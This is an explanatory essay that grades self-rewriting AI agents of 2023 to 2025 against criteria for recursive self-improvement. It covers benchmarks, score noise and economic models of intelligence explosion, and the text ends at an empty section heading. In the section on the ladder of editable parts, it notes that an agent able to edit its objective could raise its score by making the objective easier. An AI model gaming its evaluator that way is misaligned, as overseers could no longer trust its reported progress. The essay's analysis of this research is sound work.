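# Scoring self-rewriting AI agents of 2023 to 2025 against criteria for recursive self-improvement

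## Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding, and what was claimed for them

Self-rewriting agents are programs that call a language model to change their own code. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published five systems that apply a language model to the code around such a model, known as scaffolding: the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), Meta Agent Search, Gödel Agent, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some of the researchers described the result as recursive self-improvement, in which a machine gets better at making itself better. Others called it a step toward that, and one team said it had not fully achieved it. Whether a system qualifies depends on what changed, whether the change lasted, whether it helped on other tasks, who made the choices, and whether early gains led to later ones.

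### Models, scaffolds and agents

Training a language model adjusts its weights, the numbers its behaviour depends on. All five systems use frozen models, meaning models whose weights do not change during an experiment, so anything that improves during a run must be outside the model.

The scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around the model that determine how it is called and what it can do. Many engineers now call it a harness, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026). An agent is a language model together with a scaffold that lets it take actions. A coding agent, for instance, can read a software project, change a file, run the tests and use any error messages in its next attempt.

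A scaffold can be very small. This one calls a model three times, scores the three answers and returns the best:

```python
def improve(solution, score, model):
    request = "Write a better version of this program:\n" + solution
    candidates = [model(request) for _ in range(3)]
    return max(candidates, key=score)
```

Suppose `solution` is a program that packs boxes into a lorry, and `score` measures how full the lorry is. The model's output varies from call to call, so the three candidates will usually differ, and `improve` returns the one that packs best. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts from a similar program, called the seed improver.

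The four lines above are also text, so a programmer can pass them to the function as its `solution`. The programmer can score an improver by running it on several tasks and averaging the results. If it returns packing programs that score 60, 70 and 80, the improver scores 70. The model might return a version that makes ten calls instead of three, or one that sends the best candidate back for another round. If the new version scores higher, it replaces the old one and can then take its own text as input. In Zelikman and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote improvers based on standard search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, while its own weights stayed the same.

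Producing a better packing program is different from producing a better `improve`, and the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is built entirely on that difference. It counts an agent as self-evolving only if the agent keeps a change to itself, uses it in later work and does better because of it. By this definition, a system that only produces better programs is solving tasks, however impressive the programs. The survey puts AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, in that category.

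### From Good's argument to a benchmark score

The idea of recursive self-improvement is decades older than language models. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave its best-known statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but declined to guess what principles they would use.

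Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge included this condition when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*, but some retellings omit it, including History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

The argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people at everything, which none of the five systems does. It also assumes that each successor's gain in design skill outpaces the added difficulty of the next improvement. If each round is harder than the last and the designers improve only a little, progress levels off. Saying that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow overlooks that possibility, and most of the dispute about present-day systems is over whether anyone has measured how the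 gains compare with the difficulty.

Good offered no algorithm either. Ren and colleagues trace the attempts to supply one, including EURISKO, a 1980s program that stored its own rules of thumb as code and could modify and test them. It had no reliable way of its own to tell a good change from a bad one. Its success depended heavily on a human user who interpreted the output and pruned the bad rules by hand, a criticism that Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the survey's authors, made in 1987.

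Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, answered that difficulty in the strictest way available: the machine may rewrite itself only after it has proved that the rewrite helps. Its starting program has two parts, an ordinary problem solver, which can be a poor one, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, the environment so far as the designer knows it, the starting program itself, and a utility to maximise. Typically the utility is the total reward that the machine can expect from now to the end of its life:

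$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

$s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ is the last step. $E_{\mu}$ is an average over $\mu$, a probability distribution of the environment's possible responses.

The searcher generates candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof, until it proves that making one of them now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. The machine then carries out that rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

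An unmodified machine would go on searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the value of leaving the program as it is includes that possibility. A rewrite passes only if it is better than continuing to search. This is why Schmidhuber can prove that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms, the available resources and the initial search strategy.

The machine must skip any change it cannot prove to be an improvement. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and a real machine will also miss improvements that take too long to prove. Schmidhuber was not troubled, writing that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people routinely adopt unproved improvements by trying them and keeping what works.

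All five recent systems rely on measured performance to guide their changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, for real AI systems, proving that a change will help is impossible in practice. Even a tool for running tests may confuse a coding agent if the tool was tuned to a different setup, and whether it helps depends on the model's training and the task. Instead of requiring a proof, they run each rewritten agent on a set of coding problems and record the score.

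A score is much weaker than a proof. It covers only the tasks in the sample, and it is noisy. For an agent that solves about half of its tasks, a test of 50 tasks has a standard error of roughly seven percentage points. A score also doesn't show whether it would be better to wait for a different rewrite, so a search that always builds on the current best version can get stuck. Partly for this reason, Zhang and colleagues keep an archive of earlier agents that later rounds can start from. Most importantly, a task score does not directly measure skill at making the next rewrite. Zhang and colleagues call the link between the two "a key assumption".

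### What the five systems edit

In STOP, the earliest of these agents, a model repeatedly rewrites the improver, a single program like the four-line example. The paper's title includes "Recursively Self-Improving Code Generation", but Zelikman and colleagues say in the abstract that "this is not full recursive self-improvement", because the model itself stays the same.

In Meta Agent Search, by contrast, the improver is a "meta agent" that never changes. It writes new agents, each as one Python function, and adds them to an archive that informs the next design. The main claim in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) is that this algorithm "can progressively invent agents with novel designs" that beat the best hand-made ones.

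The boldest wording belongs to Gödel Agent. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, let an agent edit its own code in the computer's memory while that code is running, including the part that does the editing. A figure caption states that the agent can "recursively improve itself without any limitation". Their description of the implementation is more modest: it grants that "current LLMs exhibit limitations" and lists the error handling and extra tools that the authors added to compensate. (LLM stands for large language model.)

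SICA edits its whole Python codebase, including its file-editing tools, its prompts and the helper agents it can call. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) call it "fully self-improving", by which they mean that one agent both does the tasks and makes the improvements, whereas Meta Agent Search uses a separate agent for each. SICA does not change its underlying model, which is frozen here too.

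The Darwin Gödel Machine also edits its own codebase, but not the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing which agent to modify next. Zhang and colleagues call it "a significant step toward self-improving AI". They envision agents that rewrite their own training scripts to produce new models, but they say clearly that they have not shown this.

Three of the five teams also claimed to be first, each at something slightly different. Zelikman and colleagues claimed the first use of language models for recursively self-improving code generation, Yin and colleagues the first self-referential agent built on a language model, and Robeyns and colleagues, more tentatively, the first self-improving agent that is a full coding agent. The last claim rests on the judgement that Zelikman's STOP handles only algorithmic puzzles and that the tools in Yin's Gödel Agent modify only small parts of the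 agent. Yin and colleagues would probably reject the second point, since they describe an agent that can rewrite all of its own code.

### The benchmarks and the models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The five systems used different ones, with different models:

| System | Models | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | GPT-4 (version of March 2023), GPT-3.5, Mixtral | Small algorithmic problems |
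| Meta Agent Search | GPT-4 to design agents, GPT-3.5 to run them | ARC (grid puzzles), DROP, MGSM, MMLU, GPQA |
| Gödel Agent | GPT-3.5 to run the agents in the constrained version | DROP, MGSM, MMLU, GPQA |
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2), with o3-mini for one helper agent | SWE-bench Verified, LiveCodeBench, two home-made coding tests |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) to edit, the same model or o3-mini to solve tasks | SWE-bench Verified, Polyglot |

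SWE-bench Verified is the most important benchmark for the two coding agents. Each task starts from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. It does not see the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, while others pass both before and after and catch accidental damage. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. OpenAI made the Verified set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers per problem, and keeping 500. Robeyns and colleagues used a random 50 of these.

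Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages, including C++, Rust and Python. The agent mostly writes a solution from scratch in a single file, which is then checked with tests. The developer of Aider, a coding assistant, uses Polyglot to evaluate it. His public leaderboard allows a second attempt after one look at the test results, but Zhang and colleagues count only the first attempt, so their figures are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's. LiveCodeBench questions resemble those of programming contests. The agent reads a problem statement and writes a program, and the score is the share of problems it solves.

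The other four benchmarks are question-and-answer tests. DROP questions require finding, counting or adding up details in a passage. Answers are scored by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "Maria Silva" and the agent returns "Silva", precision is 1 because everything returned is right, recall is 1/2 because half of the answer is missing, and F1, their harmonic mean, is about 0.67. MGSM consists of school mathematics word problems in several languages, each with a single number as the answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The score for these three is accuracy, the percentage of answers that are correct. Blind guessing among four options gets 25% on MMLU and GPQA. GPT-3.5 did only slightly better on GPQA, scoring 29.2% in Yin and colleagues'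 comparison when told to reason step by step.

All of these models are now old; the newest, o3-mini, came out in January 2025. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, OpenAI reports, while the two self-editing coding agents had reached at best 53% (SICA, on its subset of 50 tasks) and 50% (the Darwin Gödel Machine). The later scores come from much stronger models, so the gap doesn't show how well self-editing works, but it does mean that the same edits may not help a current model.

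In the same month, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its engineers had audited 138 of the 500 problems, those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. The audit covered only hard problems, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 faulty problems it found are at least 16% of the total. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

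OpenAI also found signs that models had been trained on the answers. The problems come from public code that many developers train their models on, and for certain tasks GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

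These faults distort a comparison between two versions of one agent less than they distort a ranking of models. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, the first agent and its descendants used the same frozen model and faced the same tests, so prior exposure would tend to raise all of their scores. Broken tests cap scores somewhere near 84%, well above what either coding agent reached. OpenAI did not probe Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Zhang and colleagues thought SWE-bench was likely in such models' training data. Exposure does weaken the case for reading a score as general programming skill, because an edit may raise the score by helping the model retrieve a fix it has already seen, and the benchmark cannot distinguish such an edit from one that helps with unfamiliar code.

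## Five conditions and how to grade each

Researchers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. Some apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people, as METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, noted in July. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by METR economist Tom Cunningham (2026), quotes more than two dozen publications on this and related ideas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor unaided, from a "more prosaic" one, in which AI makes the laboratories increasingly productive.

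Each of the five systems receives separate grades for meta-level change, persistence, generality, autonomy and sustained returns. These grades are more informative than a plain yes or no, which would mostly depend on the grader's preferred definition of recursive self-improvement. The list of conditions is an analytic choice, not a standard, and nobody has checked how often independent readers would agree when using it.

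### Where the conditions come from

The conditions of sustained returns and autonomy come from Good, who described ultraintelligent machines that design their own successors, with each generation better at design than the last. The condition of meta-level change comes from Schmidhuber, whose Gödel machine can rewrite even its own proof searcher.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Self-modification is only a change of code. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves to escape detection without becoming more capable. Self-improvement makes a program perform better, as when a genetic algorithm tunes its settings, but the large gains tend to come early. A recursive self-improver also "gets better at getting better". Yampolskiy excluded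 gains from extra hardware, because a program that receives more memory is no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory.

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) formally defines recursive self-improvement. The system holds one program at a time. That program generates a candidate, which replaces it if the candidate has a better score. The score has to rank programs by their ability to generate good later programs, which may differ from their ability at other tasks.

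In Wang's example with four programs, the score is the expected number of steps to the best program, so lower is better. A program that writes the best one three times out of four scores 4/3. Another program never writes the best one, but at each step it has a 58% chance of writing the program that scores 4/3. Its score is 1/0.58 + 4/3, or about 3.06, which reflects what its successor can do. Wang admits that computing these scores takes longer than checking every program for the best one, so real systems need a substitute. All five here use performance on tasks.

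Persistence and generality come more from recent surveys, including the one by Zhou and colleagues. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 114 studies and separated claims about the final agent from claims about the process that produced it. The five conditions omit one of their process claims, repeatability, which means that a fresh run from the same start would also produce gains. Of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, only 22% evaluated two or more full reruns. Even an accurate grade of a single run may therefore be wrong for the method as a whole.

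### Rules for grading

The grader reads the algorithm, the results and any ablations (runs with one part removed), then grades what happened in the reported runs. Edits that the code permits but that did not occur in any run do not count. The paper's description is enough to establish how the system was built, for instance that the improver is fixed, but a gain must be measured. If the evidence falls between two grades, the lower one applies. "Not tested" is not a low grade, because a later experiment could change it to any other grade.

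| Condition and question | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta-level change:** did the run change the improver? | It changed the search procedure or something higher on the ladder below, and later rounds used the result | It changed only the improver's prompts, tools or workflow | The improver is fixed, or no edit reached it | The improver is editable, but the authors don't report whether any edit reached it |
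| **Persistence:** does later work use the change? | Later rounds and later tasks both use it | Only one of them does | The change ends with the current answer | The system saves changes, but nobody reports any later use |
| **Generality:** does the gain hold beyond the selection tasks? | It holds on unused tasks, including another kind of task or another model | It holds only on unused tasks of the same kind, or only on some other kinds | It disappears on unused tasks | All scores come from the selection tasks |
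| **Autonomy:** who chooses what to change, what to keep and what to aim at? | The system makes all three choices | The system makes one or two | People make all three | The authors don't say |
| **Sustained returns:** do later rounds gain because earlier ones made the improver better? | Matched comparisons at several points in the run favour the later improver | One comparison favours the changed improver | The improver is fixed, or the comparison shows no advantage | The only evidence is the score over time |

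### Meta-level change and the ladder of editable parts

Yin and colleagues have a convenient notation for the difference between a fixed improver and one that can change. With a fixed improver,

$$\pi_{t+1} = I(\pi_t, r_t), \qquad r_t = U(\mathcal{E}, \pi_t)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's policy, its way of solving tasks in round $t$. The utility function $U$ scores that policy in the environment $\mathcal{E}$, and the improver $I$ uses the score $r_t$ to write the next policy. $I$ has no subscript because it is the same in every round. In a self-referential agent it gets one:

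$$\pi_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(\pi_t, I_t, r_t, g)$$

The improver now takes its own code as an input, along with the policy, the score and a goal $g$, and returns new versions of both the policy and itself. The scoring function still comes from outside. The equation describes only Yin and colleagues' design, so a grader also has to check what their implementation did when it ran.

The notation treats the improver as one object, but a run may change one piece of it and leave the rest alone. The pieces form a rough ladder, starting with the prompt:

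| Part of the improver | An example of an edit |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "Fix the bug" becomes "reproduce the bug, then fix it" |
| Tools | A new tool replaces single lines, so the model need not rewrite whole files |
| Workflow | A second model call reviews each change before the tests run |
| Search procedure | Each round tries ten candidates instead of three, or goes back to an older version |
| Selection rule | A new version has to win on two sets of tasks instead of one |
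| Objective | Speed counts towards the score as well as correctness |
| Model weights | The system retrains its model on its own successful attempts |

Changes confined to prompts, tools and workflow earn "partly met" because they mainly affect how well the improver writes a single candidate. "Met" requires an edit to the search procedure, which affects which candidates the system considers at all. The threshold could reasonably be lower. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026), a position paper without experiments, calls a process recursive once accepted changes alter the improver or the space it effectively searches. Rewriting a prompt could satisfy that definition, though repeating a fixed prompt would not.

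An edit isn't better just because it is higher on the ladder. An agent that can edit its objective can raise its score by making the objective easier. Chen and colleagues put changes to the evaluator in a separate category, and they point out that an improver may be editable without becoming more effective.

A borderline case is an improver with fixed code that reads a growing file. If the file lists earlier agents and their scores, the improver has more data but the same method, and the grade is "not met". If the improver writes itself advice there, such as "check the imports before editing", and follows it in later rounds, the grade is "partly met" because the file has become part of its prompt.

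### Persistence

Zhou and colleagues require that a later round actually reuse a saved change, because a lesson in a memory file has no effect if it is never retrieved. They exclude Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, when it produces only a better answer, because the next task then starts with the same agent as before.

Suppose an agent writes a small script while fixing a bug, uses it for the rest of the fix, and then loses it. Zhou and colleagues accept reuse within one task, so they could count this as self-evolution if the script helped. Under the rules here, this example only partly meets the condition, because the agent reuses the script in later steps of the same task but not in later tasks.

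An agent can keep a bad change, such as a general rule that it drew from a quirk of one project and applies everywhere. A grade of "met" for persistence therefore means only that the change lasted.

### Generality

When a system keeps the best of many versions, the winner's score on the selection tasks is partly luck. Testing the winner on tasks that played no part in the selection removes that advantage. This test appears in 60% of the 90 self-described recursive systems that Chen and colleagues coded, and in 45% of the smaller random sample that a person coded independently. Fresh tasks may not be enough if a language model grades the results. If the same model, or a closely related one, judged the candidates during the run, its mistakes can inflate both scores.

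Good results on new tasks of the same kind are only partial evidence, since an agent might have adapted to the format of one benchmark. Zelikman and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that can justify a grade of "met". They took an improver developed on one algorithmic puzzle and applied it, without further optimisation, to five other tasks.

An agent that gains on three new benchmarks and loses on a fourth partly meets this condition. Yampolskiy anticipated that general-purpose software might improve in one area but get worse in another, which makes it hard to say that the new version is better. The grade covers only the kinds of task that the authors tried. Even if every reported number is sound, Chen and colleagues call it a "scope gap" when authors claim improvement in open-ended domains but test only on problems that a computer can check.

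### Autonomy

Engineers write every system's starting code, so autonomy has to depend on choices made during the run. The choice of which versions to keep counts as the system's if engineers write a rule in advance, such as "keep the higher score", and then leave the system alone. If they pick promising versions by hand or restart from a favourite, the choice counts as theirs. The aim also counts as theirs whenever they supply the benchmark and the system cannot replace it.

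None of these conditions requires a single program to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement by AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers working together, and recommends that anyone who calls such a process autonomous specify how much of the work people do and at which points. Yampolskiy would not call today's teams of people and AI self-improving, because the scientists stay the same while their tools get better.

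EURISKO partly meets this condition because it chose what to change but relied on its user to decide much of what to keep.

### Sustained returns

An agent with a fixed improver can score 40%, 50%, 56% and 59% in successive rounds just by trying more candidates, and a chart of the best score so far can never go down. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and is then applied to itself. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and further passes would soon achieve nothing.

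A rising rate of improvement is better evidence. Scores of 40%, 42%, 46% and 54% have gains that double each time, as one would expect if the improver were getting better. But one lucky edit could produce the last jump, or the later rounds might have used more computation. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore measures improvement against work. A system shows "recursive gain" if the successor it helps to build needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size, or makes a bigger improvement with the same resources. Such gains must continue along a sequence of systems to count as recursive self-improvement.

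A plateau is also ambiguous, because the remaining tasks are often the hardest and the score may flatten even while the improver gets better. The grade is "not tested" when the only evidence is a score curve, whether it is rising or flat.

A higher grade requires a comparison that isolates the improver, such as giving an earlier and a later version the same starting agent and the same budget. Of the 26 studies in Chen and colleagues' collection that claimed a better improver, only 4 made that comparison. A control run with a frozen improver gives weaker evidence. If the run with the editable improver finishes ahead, editing helped over the whole run, but by then the two improvers have been working on different agents, so this comparison doesn't isolate the improver. In that case, the condition is partly met.

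### When gains feed themselves

Later gains can shrink over time even if they depend on a better improver. Whether they are large enough to drive acceleration on their own is a harder question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) address it for AI research as a whole in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They avoid the disputed term and look for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute.

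Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, $A$, which is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model of given ability. $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which researchers and AI systems add to it, and $C$ is the capability of the AI. The strength of each link is an elasticity: the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The total effect of $A$ on $\dot{A}$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_{\dot{A},A} = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

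The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, which may be harder to find once the easy ones are gone. The product is the AI feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster.

The threshold is 1. If the total is 0.5 and $A$ doubles, discoveries come about 1.41 times as fast, but they add to a stock twice the size, so the growth rate falls by 29%. If the total is 1.2, they come about 2.3 times as fast and the growth rate rises by 15%. A total of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth.

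Cunningham and colleagues compared this with the real world using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, and estimated the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5. The loop then passes the threshold if one more index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

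Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with Claude, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same range would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

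This is a rough calculation, as they acknowledge. They have almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability. They also think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high; if so, the true value is even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may contribute more per point, so they do not rule out an acceleration soon.

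One of their extensions is relevant to scaffolds. Suppose a process has two necessary parts whose required effort adds up, so that overall efficiency $A$ satisfies $1/A = 1/A_1 + 1/A_2$, and AI can improve only $A_2$. If both parts start at 1, overall efficiency is 0.5. Making $A_2$ ten times better raises it to 0.91, and a hundred times better to 0.99, but it can never pass 1, so the "growth spurt" stalls. An agent that edits the scaffold around a frozen model may stall in a similar way if the model limits what better tools and prompts can achieve.

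Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the time per feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. A self-editing agent that must run a full benchmark in every round cannot meet that condition. But the paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a finite date, and the benchmark requirement does not rule that out. A grade of "met" for sustained returns requires neither kind of growth, only that later gains depend on a better improver.

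### Strict and lenient readings

On the strict view, a system must change its model's weights to count as recursively self-improving. Zelikman and colleagues applied this standard to their own system and said it fell short of full recursive self-improvement. The argument is that a scaffold can only bring out what the model is already capable of, so further rounds of rewriting it eventually yield little, whereas training a better model raises the limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets a higher bar, requiring that a system be able to fully build its own successor.

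But a change of weights is a poor test of whether the improver changed. Ordinary training changes a network's weights under a fixed procedure, which in Yin and colleagues' notation is a new $\pi$ and the same $I$. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program learned from its results, but Ren and colleagues don't count it as fully self-improving because its learning algorithm stayed fixed. A Gödel machine, by contrast, could rewrite its whole improver without having any weights.

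On the lenient view, any loop in which a system edits itself qualifies. This view has some merit because users deal with the whole agent, and a new tool can change what it does as surely as new weights can. Ren and colleagues add that scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse, so researchers can study self-editing on a small scale before anyone tries it on the model. But taken literally, the lenient view also includes a virus that disguises its own code. Requiring an improvement excludes the virus but is still too broad, because, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, almost any technology in human history has contributed to its own improvement. For example, machinists use lathes to make parts for better lathes.

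Under the strictest condition, none of the five systems qualifies, because all of them use frozen models. A lenient reader would accept any system that edits itself. Neither judgment depends on whether the edits made the improver any better, a question that experiments can help answer.

### Grading a prompt optimiser

In an invented example, a company uses a language model to sort customer emails into five departments. A separate program, the optimiser, gives a model the current sorting prompt and ten misfiled emails, instructs it to write a better prompt, and tests the result on 200 labelled emails. It keeps the new prompt if the score is higher. Engineers start the optimiser and let it run for 20 rounds without intervening. The score rises from 71% to 84%, with all of the gain in the first eight rounds. On 200 other emails, the original prompt scores 70% and the final one 80%. The company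 then puts the final prompt into daily use.

The meta-level change condition is not met, because the optimiser's own request for a better prompt has the same wording in round 20 as in round 1. Prompts are on the ladder, but the one that changed is the sorter's.

Persistence is met, because each round starts from the best prompt so far and the company uses the final one on new emails. Generality is partly met. The gain was 13 points on the selection emails and 10 on the others, so most of it carried over, but nobody tested the prompt on another kind of task or with another model. Autonomy is also partly met, because the optimiser chose the new wording and which versions to keep, but the engineers set the aim.

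The agent does not meet the condition of sustained returns because its optimiser is fixed and could not have become better at optimising. It would not have met the condition even if its score had kept rising to the end instead of flattening after round eight.

If the engineers also let the optimiser rewrite its own request, and the logs show that it did so and used the new version, the grade for meta-level change becomes "partly met". The grade for sustained returns becomes "not tested", even if the final score rises to 90%, because the new request may not have contributed to the increase. To find out, the engineers could give the original sorting prompt to both the old and the new optimiser, allow each the same number of model calls, and compare the resulting prompts on emails that neither optimiser has used.

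## Tests that show whether the improver itself got better

A fixed improver can raise the best score so far just by trying more candidates, and its curve may look much like that of an improver that is getting better. In the two invented runs below, an improver repeatedly rewrites the same seed agent, which scores 20%, and the run keeps the best rewrite so far. The rewrites' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. In run A the improver is frozen, and its rewrites average 30% throughout. In run B the improver also edits itself, and the average slowly rises to 34%.

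| Rewrites tried | Run A (frozen): best so far | Run A: average new rewrite | Run B (changing): best so far | Run B: average new rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 38% | 30% | 38% | 30% |
| 16 | 44% | 30% | 45% | 32% |
| 64 | 49% | 30% | 51% | 34% |

The best-so-far columns are almost the same, although the improver in run B now adds an average of 14 points to the seed's score instead of 10. In a real run, the averages wouldn't show whether the improver got better either, because it usually rewrites recent agents instead of the seed. A rewrite of a better agent tends to score higher whichever improver wrote it.

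*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days. Seven of them beat the best agent so far, and the top score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Only the research agent improved, because the human-engineered agent that proposed all 99 rewrites did not change.

### Noise in the scores

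A best-so-far curve can rise even if no rewrite is better than the seed, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. For an agent that solves a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of an agent's score is about 7 percentage points on 50 tasks and 3.5 points on 200. Suppose an experimenter scores 16 agents once each on 50 tasks, and all of them have a true success rate of 50%. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top agent's score will be about 12 points too high. With 200 tasks, it will still be about 6 points too high.

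These figures come from treating every task as a coin flip, which is the worst case for agents that all take the same test. Real tasks differ in difficulty. If every agent has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, the average is still 50%, but the standard deviation from one scoring to the next falls to about 4 points. The best of 16 then looks about 7.5 points better than it is.

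Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Evolution Bench*, measured this kind of noise by repeatedly scoring an unchanged coding agent on the same 40 tasks. With the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, the gaps between the highest and lowest scores in three series of four runs were 7.5, 5 and 12.5 points. If a coin flip decided each task, the gap would be about 16 points, so the lower estimate of noise is closer to reality. Even so, the unchanged agent's score fell from 62.5% to 52.5% in one series.

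Li and colleagues therefore subtract the unchanged agent's gain or loss from that of the agent under test, and count the difference only if it is larger than the unchanged agent's own range. With DeepSeek, seven of nine runs passed, but none of the three update methods passed in every run on all three models tested. The threshold is also fairly low. The difference combines four noisy scores, so its standard deviation is about as large as the threshold, and roughly one run in six would pass by luck.

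Comparing two agents task by task removes some of the noise. Suppose the old agent solves 25 of 50 tasks and the new one solves 30. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be about 10 points. But if the new agent solves the same 25 tasks and five more, the standard error is only about 4 points, because task difficulty moves both scores in the same direction.

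Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, use a paired sign test, which ignores every task on which the two agents have the same result. If the agents differ on $M$ tasks and the new one wins $n_+$ of them, the test gives the probability that a fair coin would do at least as well:

$$P\left(\mathrm{Bin}(M, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge n_+\right)$$

If the two agents are equally good, the new one has a 3% chance of winning all five tasks on which their results differ. If it instead wins 15 tasks and loses 10, the overall scores are still 30 and 25, but an equally good agent would do at least that well 21% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart when researchers publish only the two percentages.

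### The frozen-improver control

For this control, the experimenter runs the search twice with the same seed, tasks and number of rounds, but lets the improver change in only one run. If the run with the changing improver finishes well ahead, repeated search with the original improver is not enough to explain the result. Zhang and colleagues ran this control on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Comparisons of this general kind are common. Chen and colleagues found them in 23 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, and most of the comparisons favoured the new process.

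The control is easy to pass if the original improver is very poor. For instance, a seed agent that can only replace whole files might make many clumsy edits. One early fix to its editing tool could then account for the entire lead over the frozen run, even if every later change to the improver was useless. A third run, with the improver frozen after the first few changes to it, would reveal this. If that run did as well as the one in which the improver kept changing, the later changes added nothing.

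### The same budget spent on more attempts

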